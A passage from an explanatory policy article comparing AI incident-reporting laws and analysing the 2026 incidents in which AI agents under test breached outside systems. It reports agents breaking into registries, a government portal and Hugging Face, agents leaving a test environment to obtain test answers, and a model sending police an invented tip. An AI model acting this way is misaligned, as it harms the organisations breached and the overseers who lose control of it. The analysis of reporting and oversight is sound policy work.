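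Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 15 days match the EU's general limit, though the law includes no explanation for the figure. SB 53 also narrowed the definition of an incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model now counts only if it results in death or injury. Cases where a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls can count without any injury, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

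New York's RAISE Act passed the legislature in June 2025 with almost the same 72-hour wording as SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to SB 53 but kept the 72-hour deadline. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, sets the same deadline and takes effect at the same time. From then on, a large developer will have to report an incident within 72 hours if it is reportable in all three states, whatever California's deadline is.

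A 72-hour deadline alone is weak evidence that an AI proposal or law borrowed from the GDPR, because other US rules use the same number. The US Defense Department has required contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours since 2013, before the EU adopted the GDPR, and New York's financial regulator has had a 72-hour rule for banks and insurers since 2017. SB 1047's "reasonable belief" is also closer to the wording of CIRCIA, the federal cyber reporting law, than to anything in Article 33 of the GDPR. Neither SB 1047 nor the RAISE Act mentions the GDPR, and no sponsor of either appears to have named it as the source.

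### The rules side by side

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Threshold | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Controller | Awareness of a personal data breach | Any breach, unless risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours |
| NIS2 | Operators of critical services | Awareness of an incident | Severe disruption or considerable damage, actual or possible | 24 hours |
| DORA | Financial firms | Classification of an incident as major | Major incident in systems supporting critical functions | 4 hours, and at most 24 after awareness |
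| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Awareness | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | 24 hours |
| CIRCIA (needs a final rule) | Critical infrastructure companies | Reasonable belief that an incident occurred, or a ransom payment | Substantial cyber incident, or any ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 after a ransom payment |
| Medical Device Regulation, Article 87 | Manufacturer | Likely causal link; limits run from awareness | Death, serious harm to health or serious public health threat | 15, 10 or 2 days |
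| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Likely causal link; limits run from awareness | One of four listed harms | 15, 10 or 2 days |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Awareness of the model's involvement (Code) | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches (Code) | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code |
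| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of very large models | Knowledge or reasonable belief | Demonstrably greater risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Discovery of a critical safety incident | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Determination that an incident occurred | Broadly as in SB 53 | 72 hours |
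| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Knowledge of a critical safety incident | Broadly as in SB 53 | 72 hours |

The threshold column matters at least as much as the deadlines. Suppose hackers steal the weights of a frontier model and nobody gets hurt. SB 1047 would probably have required a report within three days. Under the EU's Code, the company has five days. SB 53 does not require a report, and the GDPR requires one only if the hackers also reached personal data.

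Some events will require two reports. If an AI recruitment tool shows applicants each other's files, the employer using it is normally the controller and has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company that built the tool may also have to report to the market surveillance authority within 15 days, since the leak arguably infringes the fundamental right to data protection. The AI Act does not displace the GDPR, so neither report replaces the other. The two authorities could easily receive different accounts of the same leak, from different companies and almost two weeks apart.

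### Borrowing a whole reporting system

Some governments go further than copying a deadline and send AI incident reports through a system they already run. Schwab and colleagues looked for AI incident reporting duties in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the US or China. They found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting, eight of which use existing channels for financial crime, cyber incidents, data and health breaches, and online safety.

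Borrowing an existing reporting channel is fast, because the regulator already has powers over the companies and they know where to report. But the channel still covers only the events it was created for. If an AI failure causes no data breach, outage or suspicious transaction, it may not have to be reported to anyone, "however severe its consequences". For instance, a chatbot could do serious harm by giving thousands of people dangerous medical advice, but Article 33 would not apply unless personal data was also breached.

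Governments can extend the triggers in existing reporting rules to cover AI. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to report when suspicion arises from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. India added AI-assisted attacks to the events that companies must report to its cyber agency within six hours. South Korea's general AI law has no channel for reporting incidents, but the country's financial supervisor asks firms to report AI incidents through the financial sector's existing reporting system. That guidance is voluntary, but it covers incidents that may still happen, which makes it broader than the EU's treatment of near misses.

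Schwab and colleagues found only one provision outside the EU with both a stated deadline and a consequence for missing it. That provision, a Brazilian rule, requires courts to report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours. It does not apply to the companies that build the models.

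## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 showed

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into other organisations' computer systems without permission, and one agent sent the police an invented tip about a murder. In the cases known so far, the agents were being trained or tested, and nobody had intended them to do any of this.

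### How the incidents came to light

| Company | What the agents reached | When | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three outside organisations | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
| OpenAI | RubyGems, an online software registry | May | Outside researchers published their findings in September |
| OpenAI | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September |
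| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets | July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
| Anthropic | A Philadelphia police tip form | 18 July | Anthropic told the police in early October and the public on 9 October |
| Google | Three companies | Nearly two months before it became public | *The Wall Street Journal* asked Google for comment |

The public did not learn of any of these cases from a mandatory report. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, traces what the public knows about the recent incidents to independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the organisations their agents breached.

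Hugging Face is the best-known victim. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), OpenAI's models left their test environment and tried to get the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face published its account five days before OpenAI did. OpenAI also notified the AI Office, published a technical report and allowed an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

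Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic contacted the three organisations its models had reached, and that the two it managed to get hold of had not detected the activity. A rule copied from Article 33 of the GDPR would fit these incidents poorly, because Article 33 puts the duty to notify on the organisation that suffers the breach. Here the AI company was the intruder, and it was sometimes the only party that could have known what had happened.

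The RubyGems case became public after about four months. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that independent security researchers found that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. In another episode, OpenAI's agents used a German-language wiki as an improvised discussion forum.

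Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the think tank CEPA, criticises Google for telling the public only when a newspaper asked. The article does not say when Google learned of the hacks or when it told the three companies. A regulator would need both dates to judge whether Google had been slow to report.

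### Delay before and after discovery

Two of the cases have fuller timelines. In each, about twelve weeks passed before the affected agency heard anything, but for different reasons.

On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a tip form. The model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or buy anything, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The tip ended up as spam and never reached investigators.

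Anthropic found the tip in late September and told the police in early October. If it found the tip on 28 September, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 1 October, 75 days after the model sent the tip. Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of those days. Even a report made immediately on discovery would have come at most a week and a half earlier.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that the Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Most of that delay came from a failure of monitoring, and a deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of an incident cannot shorten that part. Anthropic rightly addressed the monitoring problem by turning off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches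 such behaviour.

OpenAI's delay in reporting an incident in Australia came partly before its security team recorded the incident and partly after. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. The documents show that an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into an online statistics portal early on 19 June and retrieved both public and non-public data. The portal is run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

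Up to 54 days passed before the incident was discovered, and at least 29 more before OpenAI reported it. If a 72-hour deadline had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. It might have argued that it was still investigating on 12 August and was not yet "aware" in the GDPR's sense, but European regulators allow only a short investigation before the 72 hours start, and four weeks is probably too long.

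According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. Phased reporting exists for cases where the investigation is unfinished. Little in the email of 10 September needed a month's work, except perhaps the assurance that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records or other personal information, and that assurance could have followed later.

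Services Australia's handling of the email added to the delay. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Agency staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard of the incident nine days after the email arrived. A rule that named a recipient and required it to monitor the inbox might have saved about as much time as an email from OpenAI a week earlier.

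Under the GDPR's division of duties, OpenAI would not have had to report to a regulator. Services Australia would have been the controller, and its 72 hours could not have started until its staff opened the email on 11 September, 84 days after the breach. It would have had to notify the regulator only if the agent had reached personal data.

Besides the portal, SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) lists three other public bodies whose websites or systems were involved: the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, the Victorian health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal what had happened, and the company apologised in late September.

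### Which incidents had to be reported

American reporting rules probably did not cover most of these incidents, so reporting them late would not have broken those rules. According to GovAI, California officials said that the Hugging Face hack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Under the state's SB 53, a loss of control over a model must be reported only if it leads to death or injury.

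Fischer and Presta point out that New York's and Illinois's 72-hour laws use essentially the same definition. No breakout so far has clearly met it, so the laws would probably not have produced any reports on the incidents in the table, even if both had been in force all year.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the EU's AI Office, but it is disputed whether Article 55 of the AI Act required it to. The doubt comes from the Act's definition of a serious incident, which lists four harms. Fischer and Presta think that the hack arguably caused none of them.

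There are two arguments for treating a cybersecurity breach as a serious incident under the EU AI Act. The first is that the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models count such breaches as serious incidents, and the Code of Practice gives its signatories five days to report them. But the guidelines are not binding and the Code is voluntary, so neither determines what the Act requires. The second is that "serious harm to property", one of the four harms in the Act's definition, could be read broadly enough to include a company's compromised servers. DLA Piper (2025) observes that many of the definition's terms are undefined or vague, so this reading is possible but uncertain.

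Fischer and Presta support their doubts with a link to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article by Herbosch (2026) and Hannes Bastians on the legal site Lawfare. Yet according to the article's summary, the hack "was reportable under the EU AI Act, but future incidents may not be". Herbosch and Bastians therefore disagree with Fischer and Presta about Hugging Face but share their worry about future incidents. An intrusion into a well-known company's infrastructure is about as strong a candidate for reporting as an incident without casualties can be. If even that is open to argument, a company can easily decide that it doesn't have to report a smaller incident.

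A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI did not report the German wiki incident either. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report serious incidents fairly narrowly.

That reading may be defensible. If the agents only did harmless tasks on RubyGems, as OpenAI maintains, there was no serious harm to report. But outside researchers disagree about what the agents were doing, and so far OpenAI itself has decided whether the incident was reportable. Under the GDPR, the regulator could check such a decision against the controller's internal record of breaches. Article 55 of the AI Act, as quoted by act legal, also requires companies to "keep track of" and document incidents, but only serious ones, so a company that classes an event as minor need not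 keep a record for the AI Office to check.

### How governments responded

The Commission warned AI developers in early September to take incident reporting seriously, and in October it began sending formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but Euronews reported that they included OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient.

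On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the Commission had asked for more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. The Commission has not yet officially opened either investigation. A spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

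If the Commission goes ahead, it could fine each company up to 3% of its annual sales. It would first have to address the AI Act's exemption for research. Bloomberg's sources argue that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, while legal experts doubt that the Act covers such failures, since both companies were running tests at the time. The AI Office also gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August, after the Hugging Face hack and Anthropic's disclosure of its three breaches.

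Judging by press reports, these cases are about how the companies contain and monitor their models. Nobody seems to be accusing OpenAI of reporting the Hugging Face hack too late, so the first enforcement of the AI Act against a frontier developer may do little to clarify what "without undue delay" means.

The US government has relied on voluntary commitments and guidance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord in late September that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. The government has also demanded immediate disclosure of incidents. Its October guidance covers more than any of the state laws, including both near misses and control incidents, in which a model acts outside its developer's control. But at the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly requires a company to report a breakout.

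Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review after the Medicare breach. The government plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

### What reformers proposed

On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how it will track, investigate and disclose cases in which its models behave in ways it did not intend. It came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides what goes into it. When OpenAI published the framework, the Medicare breach was not yet public and the Australian prime minister's office had not heard of the breach.

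In its later apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI offered to work with governments to develop practical ways of identifying and disclosing such incidents.

Two days after OpenAI's framework, GovAI proposed changes to the law itself. Its brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends that policymakers:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
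- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- require more reliable attribution, so that others can trace an agent's actions to their source
- specify which data developers must preserve
- pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports
- require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry

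None of the seven is a shorter deadline.

The case for the first two is strong. All the incidents in the table happened in training or testing, and most did little visible damage. A law that required reporting only after a death, or after harm from a released product, would have covered almost none of them, even though they exposed weaknesses that could lead to serious harm if an agent were more capable or put to worse use.

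The objection to requiring near-miss reports is that there could be too many of them. OpenAI's retrospective review alone covered billions of runs, and developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to study it. SB 53 already excludes deception that occurs in tests designed to elicit it. If every odd result inside a sealed test counted as a near miss, the AI Office could have to sort through trivial reports, as the Irish data protection regulator does. Lawmakers could avoid much of this by limiting the duty to cases where an agent affects a system outside the test without permission. Companies would then file few reports but would still have to report an agent that broke into a government portal.

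METR's work on Hugging Face is a precedent for independent investigation. According to GovAI, the voluntary investigations of 2026 identified concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open. The EU's rules do not require outside investigations or routine sharing of what developers learn. But investigators would need access to unreleased models, internal logs and details of security weaknesses, which could all do damage if leaked. Investigations also take time and expert staff, so they make sense for a handful of serious cases each year and cannot replace a quick first report.

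The recommendations on attribution and data preservation are less prominent but important for incident reporting. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models reached had noticed nothing, and an organisation that does notice an intruder may not be able to tell whose agent it was. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it still had records of runs from weeks earlier. A company that deletes such records may never become aware of an incident, in which case the reporting period never starts.

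Safe harbours, which protect companies from penalties based on their own reports, are the hardest provision to judge. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack and Anthropic published its own breaches, and both now face possible formal investigations over them. Other developers may conclude that disclosure will hurt them, especially when the victim has noticed nothing. A safe harbour would weaken the incentive to stay silent.

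But a safe harbour could also excuse a company that broke into somebody else's systems through carelessness, and the victims could reasonably object. It might reward firms that report only because a journalist or a victim is about to publish. A narrow version could protect only prompt reports and leave victims free to sue. It is unclear whether even that would bring in more reports, because Germany's similar protection for breach notifications has produced no good evidence either way. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is therefore reasonable, provided that somebody measures whether companies report more under it.
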